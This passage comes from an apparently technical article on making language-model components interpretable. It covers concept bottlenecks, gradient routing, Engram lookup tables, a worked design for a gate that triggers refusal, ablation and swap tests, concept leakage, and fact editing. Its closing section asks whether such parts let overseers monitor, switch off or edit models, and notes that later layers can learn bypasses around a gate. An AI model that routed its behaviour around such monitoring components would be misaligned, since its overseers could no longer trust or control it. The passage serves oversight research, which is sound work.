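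L(rest) trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones leave out, and L(independence) penalises correlation between the two groups. Because the labels apply to passages instead of single tokens, L(concept) compares each label with the chance that the concept occurs at least once in the passage. This chance is 1 − Π(1 − k(t)), where k(t) is the concept's value at token t. For example, if the values at three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.84.

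Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. On new text, the concepts supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to token scores, and ε the rest. But that figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the output depends on the labelled ones.

A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The exact split partly answers this, because an active concept does change the token scores. The objection is stronger for the earlier layers, which hold most of the model's parameters. They could put a topic label on k while sending the information that determines the answer through the unlabelled concepts. They could also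 encode extra information in the labelled values, a problem called concept leakage. Guide Labs tries to limit leakage by replacing the predicted labels with the true ones during part of the training.

The source of these labels is a more basic limitation for a known-entity gate. Another model produced them by reading the text, which works for topics such as investing, but a text doesn't show whether a particular model can recall the people it mentions.

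### Sending learning to chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the training loss unchanged and controlled which weights could learn from which data. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the loss. Gradient routing blocks some of these signals according to a label on the data. If a is the output of part of the network, the method replaces it with

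m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

The function stop leaves a value unchanged but lets no gradient through. The sum therefore equals a for any m, and the model's output stays the same. The weights that produced a receive the usual gradient from this example when m = 1, and none through this route when m = 0.

In a 0.7-billion-parameter language model, the researchers chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". In the first eight layers, they confined learning on those tokens to 80 neurons per layer. They then deleted the neurons, retrained the model briefly on general text, and gave it two virology examples to see how easily it would recover. Its loss on virology text stayed 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 on general text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement barely changed the virology figure, so the neurons had also learned related material.

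Before any retraining, however, deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. The rest of the model clearly used them for much more than virology, so interpreting them as a virology detector would have been misleading.

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". In another model, they confined learning on the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. That coordinate also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had received no special treatment. They suggest that once a useful feature forms in one place, it reduces the errors that would otherwise cause the model to learn it elsewhere. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it also means the labels don't fully determine what the part will represent.

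### Labelling familiarity or recall

Recent evidence suggests that if a known-entity gate were trained in the obvious way, with famous names labeled as known and invented ones as unknown, it would detect familiarity, which is a poor guide to whether the model can answer correctly.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In every model, a simple measure of how concentrated the activity was at the end of a question separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 for athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Yet the models gave five correct answers out of five for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes, in order of model size. Some failures were replies cut off at the length limit, but more lenient marking still passed only 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often identified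 the person and then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. A gate trained to separate famous names from invented ones would be open for all of these athletes.

The Polish models also barely used the signal. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. A gate would have almost no declining behaviour to control, so a designer would have to train that behaviour as well.

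Gemma-4-12B does decline to answer some questions. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka added a direction for familiarity to its residual stream at layer 30. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model then wrote fluent, made-up biographies. He tested the direction on the same athletes he had used to build it, 42 in each group, and added it at every token. The result shows that such a direction can control refusal, but not that Gemma ordinarily relies on it. Without the added direction, Gemma declined in 52–64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, and in 3% of its answers about cities.

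Labelling each question by whether the model can answer it avoids the problem with fame. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, did this for five models and 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact in both Arabic and English. They sampled eight answers to each question and called the fact known if at least 75% were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise.

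A linear classifier on the residual stream at the end of the question then separated known facts from unknown ones before the model had written anything. Its AUC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. The larger models scored lower, but this is weak evidence of a trend because only the two Gemma models belong to the same family. Article popularity alone gave an AUC of at most 0.60, so it does not explain the classifier's results. The test was easier than real use because it left out weak facts and counted as unknown only facts the model never answered correctly.

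### A design for a known-entity gate

None of the models described so far was built with a separate known-entity gate. Some researchers tune models to decline questions they can't answer, but this trains the replies without specifying which internal part should produce them. Teaching a model to output a special "I don't know" token has the same limitation. Brzezinka also tested a classifier outside the model that reads the model's activity and can stop it from answering.

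The most similar example is a small game-playing network that Cloud and colleagues trained to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts. It has one module for each target and a gating network that mixes them. When a label was available, training updated only the module for the target the player had reached and taught the gating network to select it. With labels for 5% of targets, the diamond module performed about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. But the researchers forced the diamond module on to get this result, so it doesn't show how well the gating network worked by itself.

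What follows is a worked design for a language model, not a published system. The gate reads the residual stream vector h at the last token of the question, in a middle layer:

g = σ(w·h + b)

The vector w and the number b are the gate's only weights, and σ is the same function as in gated attention. The gate reads at the end of the question to help avoid mistakes like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku made about Karpathy. At the last token of a name, the model often hasn't processed what the question asks, so a gate there could only measure familiarity with the name. In Aijaz and colleagues' three models, the best layer for a classifier at the end of the question was between 50% and 69% of the way up.

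The training target y is the share of eight sampled answers that are correct:

L(gate) = −[ y·log g + (1 − y)·log(1 − g) ]

If the model is right six times out of eight, this loss is lowest at g = 0.75, where it is 0.56. It rises to 0.65 at g = 0.9, so the gate learns a graded value. The table gives three invented cases.

| Question | Correct answers out of 8 | Target for g | Reply used in training |
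|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of a famous player | 8 | 1 | The correct answer |
| Title of a paper by a well-known researcher | 2 | 0.25 | None |
| Birthplace of an invented player | 0 | 0 | "I don't know" |

Training on the second question updates only the gate. Aijaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on facts that were new to it led it to hallucinate, so the design uses correct answers only where the model already produces them.

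Some labels for unknown facts can come from another model. When one model didn't know a fact, a model from a different family usually didn't either (76% to 99% agreement). Much of that agreement arose because the facts were obscure and every model failed on most of them. Models agreed far less on known facts, so the designer should test those on the model that will have the gate.

### What the gate controls and what may learn

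The gate acts on a later layer. At the end of the question and at every token of the reply, it adds a vector v, scaled by how far the gate is closed:

x → x + (1 − g)·v

With g = 1 it adds nothing, and with g = 0 it adds all of v. Training sets v so that adding it makes the model decline. The steering result makes it plausible that a single vector is enough in Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka did not test whether steering could make models that never refuse start refusing.

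Without further limits, training would soon change what g means. The design blocks three gradients:

1. The next-token loss cannot change w or b. If it could, training would move g towards whatever helped predict the text, such as the language of the question.
2. The gate's loss cannot change the layers below. The gate then has to read a signal the model already has, and the labels cannot reshape the residual stream to suit it.
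3. When the training reply is "I don't know", only v can learn from it. Otherwise the other layers would learn to recognise unanswerable questions and decline by themselves, which would be a bypass.

A model such as Gemma-4-12B already declines by its own route, and these blocks leave that route intact. Swap training can deal with it. The designer runs one question with the value of g from another and penalises the model if its choice between answering and declining doesn't follow the copied value. The full loss is then

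L = L(token) + λ₁L(gate) + λ₂L(swap)

Setting g low on a question the model can answer should make it decline, and this trains v. Setting g = 1 on a question about an invented person should make it start to answer. The gate adds nothing at g = 1, so any refusal comes from the original route, and L(swap) must be able to change the other layers to remove it. A question about an invented person has no correct answer to train on, so the loss can cover only whether the reply opens by declining.

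This second kind of swap trains the model to make something up whenever the gate is wrongly open. A designer who mainly wants fewer false biographies might therefore keep the original refusals as a backup. But that backup would bypass the gate, so g would no longer reliably predict the reply.

### Keeping the labels up to date

If the designer finishes the main training first, freezes the lower layers and then adds the gate, the labels should stay roughly accurate. If the main training continues, some "unknown" labels will become outdated, and L(gate) will train the gate to suppress correct answers. The vectors in the stream will also change, so w can become outdated even where the labels are still right.

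The designer therefore has to sample new answers from time to time, but the gate can corrupt them. Once it closes for a question, the model declines all eight times, so the score is 0 out of 8 and the question keeps its "unknown" label even if the model has since learned the answer. Setting g to 1 during labelling avoids this, as long as no other part of the model causes it to decline. This isn't possible in a model tuned to decline without a separate gate.

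Some labels also change by chance. When Aijaz and colleagues sampled new answers from the same model, 98.9% of unknown labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of weak ones did. If 5% of the unknown labels change between two versions of a model, the newer version has probably learned something, but a change in a third of the weak labels could be sampling noise.

Relabelling need not take much compute. One sampled answer per fact was enough to identify unknown facts with 91–97% precision, though distinguishing known facts from weak ones took at least four. Sampling one answer for every fact, and more only where the first suggested some knowledge, cut the estimated time to label the whole collection for Gemma-4-12B from about 39 hours to about 7 on a machine with eight GPUs. The classifiers needed only 5,000 labelled facts per model, so a designer could relabel a set of that size for every saved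 version.

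## Testing whether the new part does the old job

A rebuilt part can match all its labels and still have little influence on the model's answers. The usual test is to switch the part off (ablation), but the result can be misleading. Performance can drop sharply after removing a part that carries no information, and barely change after removing one that fully controls the answers. The table gives a fuller procedure.

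| Test | What to do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Size-matched baseline | Train a model with the same parameters and computation but without the part | The baseline does as well or better |
| 2. Swap | Copy the part's value from one input's run into another's | The output stays the same, or changes in a way unrelated to the copied value |
| 3. Fixed gate | Hold the gate at one value for every input | The model does as well as with the learned gate |
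| 4. Scrambled contents | After training, overwrite what the part stores | Performance barely changes |
| 5. Frozen noise | Train again with random contents that cannot learn | The new model is nearly as good |
| 6. New kinds of input | Test on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit or train the part | The part stops tracking its variable, or makes answers worse |
| 7. Fine-tuning | Repeat the swap and gate tests on every later version | The part still matches its labels, but the output no longer follows it |

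### Engram in an image generator

Wang, He and colleagues ran versions of the first five tests in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* Their generator represents a picture as a 16 × 16 grid of tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 4,096 visual patterns, and predicts them one at a time. They added Engram tables at four of its 24 layers, with keys made from the last two or three tokens. Images seem well suited to such a table because the same bits of sky, fur and brick recur in pictures of different things. They scored the generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far their statistics are from those of real images, so lower is better.

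In the baseline test, the total number of parameters was fixed, and the tables took up between 10% and 83% of it. The plain generator scored 2.02, and every version with tables did worse. The most closely studied version, with 37% of its parameters in tables, scored 2.43. This comparison is somewhat harsh on Engram because a bigger table meant a narrower network, so the versions with tables also used less computation. In the language experiments, both kinds of model used the same amount. The image result shows that the table was a poor use of parameters, but not what it added to the narrower network. Measuring that would have required an equally narrow network with no table.

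For the swap test, they reran the model on 2,000 images it had generated, but fed its lookup with tokens from other images. They measured the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of each next token before and after the swap. The divergence is 0 when the predictions don't change. The last two rows of the table show stronger interventions on the same model, and the last row is the scrambling test.

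| What the researchers changed | Divergence | Average new rank of the model's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tokens from an image of the same class | 0.215 | 4.5 |
| Lookup tokens from an image of a different class | 0.216 | 4.6 |
| Lookup tokens from a random image | 0.321 | 6.1 |
| Same row for every lookup | 2.27 | 293 |
| Table overwritten with noise | 4.03 | 1,314 |

A lookup from a picture of a goldfish worked as well for a picture of a macaw as a lookup from another macaw picture. The paper calls the first three results statistically indistinguishable, although random donors moved the predictions 50% further than the others did. It treats the test as evidence that the lookup doesn't select content.

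That conclusion is too strong for this test. A row keyed by two or three neighbouring tokens should hold what tends to follow that bit of sky or fur. The same bit of sky can appear behind a macaw or an airliner, so the class of the whole image is the wrong property to match. The test also measured only how far the predictions moved. A better version would check whether they moved towards the tokens that came next in the donor image, as they should if the lookup retrieves local patterns.

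The gate test gives clearer evidence. If Engram's gate adjusts to context as Cheng and colleagues intended, it should beat any constant gate value. These FID scores come from 10,000 images instead of the usual 50,000, which raises every score, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Gate | FID |
|---|---|
| 0 (switched off) | 115.09 |
| 0.10 | 4.49 |
| 0.25 | 4.52 |
| Learned | 4.89 |
| 0.50 | 4.92 |
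| 0.75 | 6.30 |
| 1 | 6.53 |

Switching the tables off ruined the images, but a constant gate of 0.10 did slightly better than the learned one. The model needed the tables' output, but not a learned gate to control when it was used. Wang and colleagues tested no value between 0 and 0.10, so the smallest contribution that would be enough is unknown.

Finally, they trained the generator from scratch with the tables fixed to random noise. FID rose only from 2.43 to 2.53, and the Inception Score, which is higher when images are varied and easy to classify, improved from 259 to 285. These figures come from one model of each kind, so the 0.10 difference in FID may be due to chance.

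In the last two tests, overwriting the learned table with noise after training wrecked the predictions, but a model trained with frozen noise from the start did almost as well as one with a learned table. The frozen noise probably worked because a frozen random table still returns the same vector whenever the same tokens occur, so the learned matrices that read the table can use that vector to identify the last two or three tokens. The frozen-noise test therefore removes the learned contents but keeps a direct link to neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers showed can be useful in itself.

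### Dependence without the intended function

Wang and colleagues conclude that most of Engram's benefit in their generator comes from the added pathway and little from the contents of the table. "Benefit" is misleading, because the plain generator beat both versions. The jump from 4.89 to 115 measures how much the rest of the network had come to depend on the pathway, not how much adding the pathway helped.

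An extreme case shows why the two can separate. Suppose a part adds the same vector c to the residual stream on every input, and a later layer learns to subtract it. If f is the rest of the computation, the model's output is

f(x + c − c) = f(x)

A part may output the same value c on every input, which a later layer then subtracts. Such a part carries no information, and a model without it could do just as well. But when researchers switch it off, the later layer still subtracts c, and the output becomes f(x − c) instead of f(x). The damage may be severe, because the network never had such inputs in training. Swapping the part's value between inputs would reveal the problem, because the value is always c and the swap changes nothing.

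Lim and Chieu (2026), in *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module*, found the same gap in a language model. They trained a small model with and without an Engram module that used a frozen table from a larger model. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The model trained without the module scored 0.821, and the model trained with it scored 0.811, or 0.905 when they switched the module off. Ablation therefore puts the module's contribution at 0.094 bits per byte, about nine times the 0.010 improvement over the model trained without it. That improvement required adding 1.5 billion parameters to a model that had 0.7 billion.

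In another experiment, switching off a standard Engram module in a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised bits per byte from 0.919 to 1.034. Lower is better, so this ablation suggested that the module helped. But the same model trained without the module scored 0.861, so the ablation was misleading on this measure. The module did raise average benchmark accuracy from 55.6% to 60.5%.

### How far this carries over to language

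A constant vector like c would damage everything the model does. In language models, by contrast, switching off Engram hurts performance far more on factual questions than on reading comprehension. The pattern of damage across tasks is better evidence of a component's function than the total amount of damage.

Chen and colleagues found a finer pattern of the same kind when they compressed the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to about one bit per number. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 6.2 points for the quarter of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and by 1.5 points for the quarter with the most. With the tables set to zero, the model still wrote well-formed answers but got the facts wrong. These failures are what we would expect if the tables hold facts about obscure things. Neither test shows whether training would have stored the same facts elsewhere if the tables had been unable to learn.

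The frozen-noise test would show that, but no published study seems to have run it on Engram in a language model. The closest experiment is in *Memory Grafting*, which filled a frozen table with vectors from three different models and kept the list of phrases the same. The table's contents clearly affected benchmark scores. A model with 0.92 billion trainable parameters averaged 45.62 with no table, 45.83 with vectors from GLM-4.7-Flash, and 46.98 with vectors from Qwen3.5.

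The reason the GLM vectors failed is less clear. They may have held little useful content, or they may have been poor identifiers, since many were nearly parallel and so hardly distinguished one phrase from another. A table of random vectors would separate the two explanations, because random vectors are excellent identifiers but have no content.

Several researchers have frozen a simpler table, which gives each token its starting vector. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) replaced the learned vectors of a 1.8-billion-parameter model with fixed 16-bit codes, repeated to fill the required width. The best of four versions predicted the last word of a passage correctly 44.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for learned vectors. On a test of physical common sense, it scored 71.5%, compared with 72.7% for learned vectors. *Emergent Semantics Beyond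 Token Embeddings* (2025) reports that a model could learn, though much more slowly, even when each token's fixed vector was an image of random black and white pixels.

The drop in performance can also be large. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026), freezing random token vectors raised perplexity from 25.9 to 46.5. The paper's model removes noise from the token vectors themselves, so their arrangement probably matters more than it does in an ordinary transformer.

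These results suggest that a language model can often work with arbitrary identifiers if its other layers can learn what each one means. Bochkov's model had to learn only 49,152 tokens, most of them common. DeepSeek's tables have 768 million rows, many of them for rare phrases, and with noise in those rows, the other layers would have to store all the associated facts. If the tables work as a memory, freezing them to noise should reduce performance only slightly on common phrases but greatly on PopQA. A small loss on PopQA would make the case for calling them a memory much weaker.

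### Backups and bypasses

A small ablation effect is as ambiguous as a large one, because other components may compensate for the part that was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model recalling a fact, another attention layer contributed more and partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same tendency in several models, on ordinary text, when single attention heads were removed. This repair was imperfect and noisy, and its extent varied from head to head.

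*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several causes of this apparent self-repair. In a well-studied circuit that identifies who receives an object in a sentence, backup heads become active when researchers remove the main ones. In other cases, no other part takes over the job, but some layers routinely lower the score of whichever answer is leading. Suppose a head adds 4 to an answer's score and a later layer responds by subtracting 2. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2.

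Normalisation can also hide some of the loss caused by removing a part. Suppose a stream vector is (3, 4), its first coordinate favours the right answer, and one part supplies 2 of that 3. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives a first coordinate of 0.6. Without the part, the vector is (1, 4) and its length is 4.12, so the first coordinate becomes 0.24. It would have been 0.20 if the length had stayed at 5, so the rescaling hides about a tenth of the loss.

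Ablating a rebuilt part may have little effect if the network has a backup or a bypass for it. A backup takes over only when the part is missing, so the part still determines the answer in normal use and its value is worth monitoring. A bypass determines the answer even while the part is working. A swap leaves the part in place, so it tests which route determines the answer in normal use.

| | Output follows the copied value | Output doesn't follow it |
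|---|---|---|
| **Ablation does great harm** | The model uses the part's value and can't easily replace it | The model depends on the part for something other than its intended job |
| **Ablation does little harm** | The part is in control, but the model has a backup | A bypass is in control, or the model doesn't need the job done |

The swaps should go in both directions, because one can work without the other, as installation did without removal in Llama 3.1 8B.

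A bypass can also develop during training, before the part has done its job. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) built two language models with lookup tables modelled on Engram. The larger model had 1.77 billion parameters in its tables. During training, the gates controlling how much the tables fed into the network closed almost completely in both models. After the first stage, the average gate value at every point where the tables fed in was between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the tables from the larger model changed its bits per byte from 0.733898 to 0.733894.

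Vollmer suggests that the model's first layers already did the lookup's job, since they contain short convolutions that combine up to four neighbouring tokens before the first lookup takes effect. He also thinks that too many phrases shared each row. Both explanations are plausible, but he did not train versions that would test them. His gate also differed from Engram's. As he writes it, the gate depends on the residual stream and a learned bias but not on the retrieved vector. It therefore could not let through only the useful rows, and closing for every token may have been the best available setting.

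### When a labelled value carries more than its label

A part can also drift from its label while remaining in control of the output. In concept leakage, a labelled value carries extra information that later layers learn to use. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

I(ĉ; Y) > I(c; Y)

Here c is the true label, ĉ is the model's value for it, Y is the final answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's value should reveal no more about the answer than the true label does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image model whose value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which the model uses to predict that the person is male.

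Leakage is easy to miss because the labels can all be right. Suppose a known-entity gate outputs 0.91 for footballers the model knows and 0.97 for chemists it knows. Both values round to "known", so the gate passes every accuracy test, but a later layer can still use the difference to tell the professions apart. If someone sets the gate to 0.97 for a footballer, the answer may shift towards chemistry.

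Leakage can occur even when the final answer is kept from influencing the labelled part during training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts that Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) showed leakage in models that learn the concepts and the answer together, and that Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) then showed it in models that learn the concepts first and the answer afterwards. In the second case, training does not reward the concept values for carrying extra information, but they carry some anyway because they are graded numbers computed from a rich input, and the layers trained later learn to use it. The known-entity gate from the previous section has the same weakness, because later layers can learn to use small differences in g.

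Rounding every value to 0 or 1 before later layers use it closes most of this channel. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. But for a known-entity gate, this rounding would also discard useful information about uncertainty. A compromise is to round g to a few steps, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This is about as precise as labels from eight sampled answers can be, and it lets g carry much less other information.

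*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leakage. One replaces the model's own concept values with the true labels. If accuracy falls, the model was using something beyond the labels. The other shuffles the concept labels among the training examples, so they carry no information about the image or the answer, and retrains the model. A model that still answers well must be getting its information some other way. One older design failed badly because its final layer read the answer from small variations in the concept values.

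A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more each predicted concept revealed about the answer than the concept's true value did. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and a fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image, bypassing its concepts. A leakage test is therefore informative only for a part that has already passed the swap test.

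### Circuits found from different inputs

A builder usually finds the original circuit on one set of prompts and then needs the new part to work on others. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested how much a circuit depends on the inputs used to find it. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C", and has to predict "D". They drew the words from four bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixture, and ran an automatic search three times for each. This produced 75 circuits across five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

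The circuits were less specialised than they looked. Different bands gave different sets of connections, and rare words gave larger circuits, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same band also gave different connections. Which connections the search finds seems somewhat arbitrary, because several routes do the same work.

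To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the model used different parts for each rule, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and they did not examine features inside a head or layer.

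They also found that a common way of scoring circuits makes them look much better than they are. Many researchers score a circuit with all of its components' outgoing connections, even those the search didn't select. Keeping only the selected connections lowered accuracy by as much as 85 points. A builder who copied only the listed connections of a high-scoring circuit could therefore end up with a part that hardly works.

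The word-frequency results are mostly reassuring for writing a specification. A builder can run the search several times and keep only the connections that recur. But frequency may matter much more for recognising names, because that depends on what the model has learned about each name, whereas copying follows the same rule for every word.

Changing the form of the prompt is also riskier than changing its words. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that different sentence templates for a single task led to systematically different circuits in three models. They also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the well-known circuit for identifying who receives an object can fail on harmless inputs. A name detector specified from questions like "What sport does X play?" might work for less famous players but fail on nicknames or on names in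 the middle of a story. The builder should find a circuit for each form of prompt and test it on all the others. If the circuits don't transfer, the specification needs more than one mechanism.

A part that works on one kind of task may not help on another. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added conditional memory to two language models and tested them on biology and chemistry. In Qwen2.5-7B, the memory raised accuracy on questions about laboratory procedures from 46% to 53%, but accuracy on a test of understanding molecules fell from 63% to 56%. That drop is not much larger than the variation between runs, but averaging the two scores would still have hidden that the memory helped on only one test.

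### After fine-tuning

Most language models go through several more rounds of training after the first, and each can change how the network uses a part. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B answered 60% of the questions about laboratory procedures correctly with or without memory. After fine-tuning, the version without memory still got 60%, but the version with memory got only 39%, a drop that testing only before fine-tuning would have missed.

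Vollmer repeated his measurements after every main stage. Fine-tuning reopened the gates slightly, to an average of 0.014 at most. Deleting the tables still changed the loss by less than 0.002 nats, even after reinforcement learning in the larger model. The tables stayed unused, so he removed them before releasing the models.

A known-entity gate would be more vulnerable to later training. The gradient blocks that keep the model from bypassing it exist only in the training code. Another team that fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, on examples of polite refusals, would be training without those blocks, perhaps unknowingly. The other layers could then learn to detect unanswerable questions without the gate. The model's answers could depend less and less on g, even if the gate's weights stayed the same and g still matched its labels. Swapping g within a few hundred pairs of questions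 would reveal this without retraining.

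## Whether oversight becomes easier or the opacity moves

A rebuilt component can work correctly and still be of little help to the people who oversee the model. They may want to read it, switch it off, edit it, or rely on it as a warning, and each of these uses needs its own evidence.

| Use | Evidence it needs | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Read it to learn what the model is computing | People predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better with the reading than without it | A plausible name for the part |
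| Switch it off to remove a behaviour | The behaviour stops on every kind of input, other abilities remain, and brief retraining doesn't restore it | A large drop in performance |
| Edit it to change one fact or rule | The change holds in other wordings and in reasoning that depends on it, and unrelated answers stay the same | Success on the prompt used for the edit |
| Rely on it as a warning | Its value predicts failures on new inputs, and still does after further training | High accuracy on the examples used to build it |

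A signal that works for one purpose can fail for another. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model operate live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. The model invented an action that wasn't on the list 32.6% of the time. A linear classifier on the residual stream predicted these invented actions with an AUC of 0.80 before the model wrote anything. Steering along the classifier's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, or about 277 corrected and 47 spoiled per 1,000 actions.

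But the researchers could not explain the failure. Their best intervention on particular attention heads and feed-forward layers corrected only 8.9% of the inventions. The direction also lost much of its steering effect when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently. An overseer could still use the classifier as a warning, but would have to recheck it whenever the prompt format changed.

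### Editing facts in a lookup table

Editing has the most direct evidence, because conditional memory gives researchers a definite place to make the change. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in lookup tables. The model uses the last two, three and four tokens of text as keys to these tables, then averages the retrieved vectors with the current token's own vector before the first layer. Unlike Engram, it has no gate.

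One of their test edits changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes four rewordings of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", with different words just before the name.
2. With all the model's weights fixed, an optimiser searches for one vector δ that makes the model predict "English" in every wording when added to the memory's output at the last token of the name. Extra terms keep δ small and limit its effect on how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a".
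3. The researchers list every key that the wordings use at that token, and solve for a change u(j) to the vector stored under each key j, so that the changes add up to roughly δ in each wording.
4. They add the changes to the stored vectors.

The third step handles a batch of edits at once by minimising

Σₚ ‖ Σⱼ A(p,j)·u(j) − δ(p) ‖² + Σⱼ λ(j)·‖u(j)‖²

Here A(p,j) is 1 if wording p uses key j and 0 if it doesn't, and δ(p) is the target for wording p. The first term measures how far each wording falls short of its target. The second penalises large changes, with a higher λ for short or common keys because more unrelated text uses them. If the rows of U are the changes, the rows of B are the targets, and Λ has the penalties on its diagonal, the solution is

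U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

If each word is one token and the edit uses only the original prompt, the keys are "Danielle Darrieux", "of Danielle Darrieux" and "tongue of Danielle Darrieux". If all three are rare, their penalties under the published settings are 0.41, 0.11 and 0.06. The solution puts 8% of δ under the two-word key, 31% under the three-word key and 57% under the four-word key. A sentence that begins "Danielle Darrieux spoke" uses only the two-word key, so it gets 8% of the intended change. If the edit covers five wordings that have only the two-word key in common, the share under that key rises to 31%.

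The table gives scores after 2,000 edits on each of two benchmarks. CounterFact uses false facts like the one about Darrieux, and an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. ZsRE uses questions with true answers, and the score is the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Method | CounterFact: edited prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | ZsRE: edited prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
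|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |
| Tuning only the memory at the subject | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| MoEEdit (changes the experts) | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 44.4 |
| UnKE (changes the experts) | 84.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 49.9 |

On CounterFact, tuning the memory at the subject worked on nearly every edited prompt but on only 59.1% of paraphrases. When the researchers gave that method the same four rewordings that EngramEdit uses, its paraphrase score rose to 90.7%. Without them, EngramEdit's score fell to 75.0%. The difference therefore comes mostly from how many wordings an edit covers, and less from EngramEdit's equation. About 2% of paraphrases used none of the keys edited for their fact, and these accounted for half of all paraphrase failures.

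The table has rows for phrases but not for facts such as Darrieux's mother tongue, so an editor has to find every phrase that leads to the fact. "Danielle Darrieux" is also a key in questions about where she was born or which films she made, so an edit could damage those answers too. The unrelated questions in both benchmarks concern other subjects, so their scores don't show whether this happens.

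Cai and colleagues also switched off the changes for one fact at a time, which involved 4.7 stored vectors on average. Of 5,850 prompts that had produced the new answer, 5,228 stopped doing so. Switching off the same number of changes made for other facts affected none of the 5,850. This is good evidence that the edit works through the vectors the researchers changed. But with the changes off, the model usually went back to preferring the old answer, so the edit overrides the old fact without erasing it. That may be enough to correct an outdated fact, but not to remove dangerous information, because the model responds to a prompt that matches none of the edited keys as it did before the edit.

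### Side effects and reasoning with edited facts

On ZsRE, EngramEdit lowered the score on unrelated questions from 41.6 to 38.3, while methods that edit the main network raised it. Cai and colleagues point out that those methods gained by correcting wrong answers, which is not the same as preserving what the model knew. But their breakdown also shows that EngramEdit changed 5.3% of the unrelated answers from right to wrong, compared with 0.6% to 3.0% for four methods that edit the main network. With EngramEdit, the model lost about one in eight of the answers it had originally got right.

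On CounterFact, 92% of the newly wrong answers to unrelated questions came from prompts that used an edited key, most often one edited for some other fact. Unrelated facts can share phrases, so the method penalises changes to common keys.

A further test measured whether the model could reason with edited facts. In one case, the edits made Fernando Santos, a Portuguese football manager, a citizen of the United Kingdom and Emmerson Mnangagwa the UK's head of state. The model had to name the head of state of Santos's country of citizenship.

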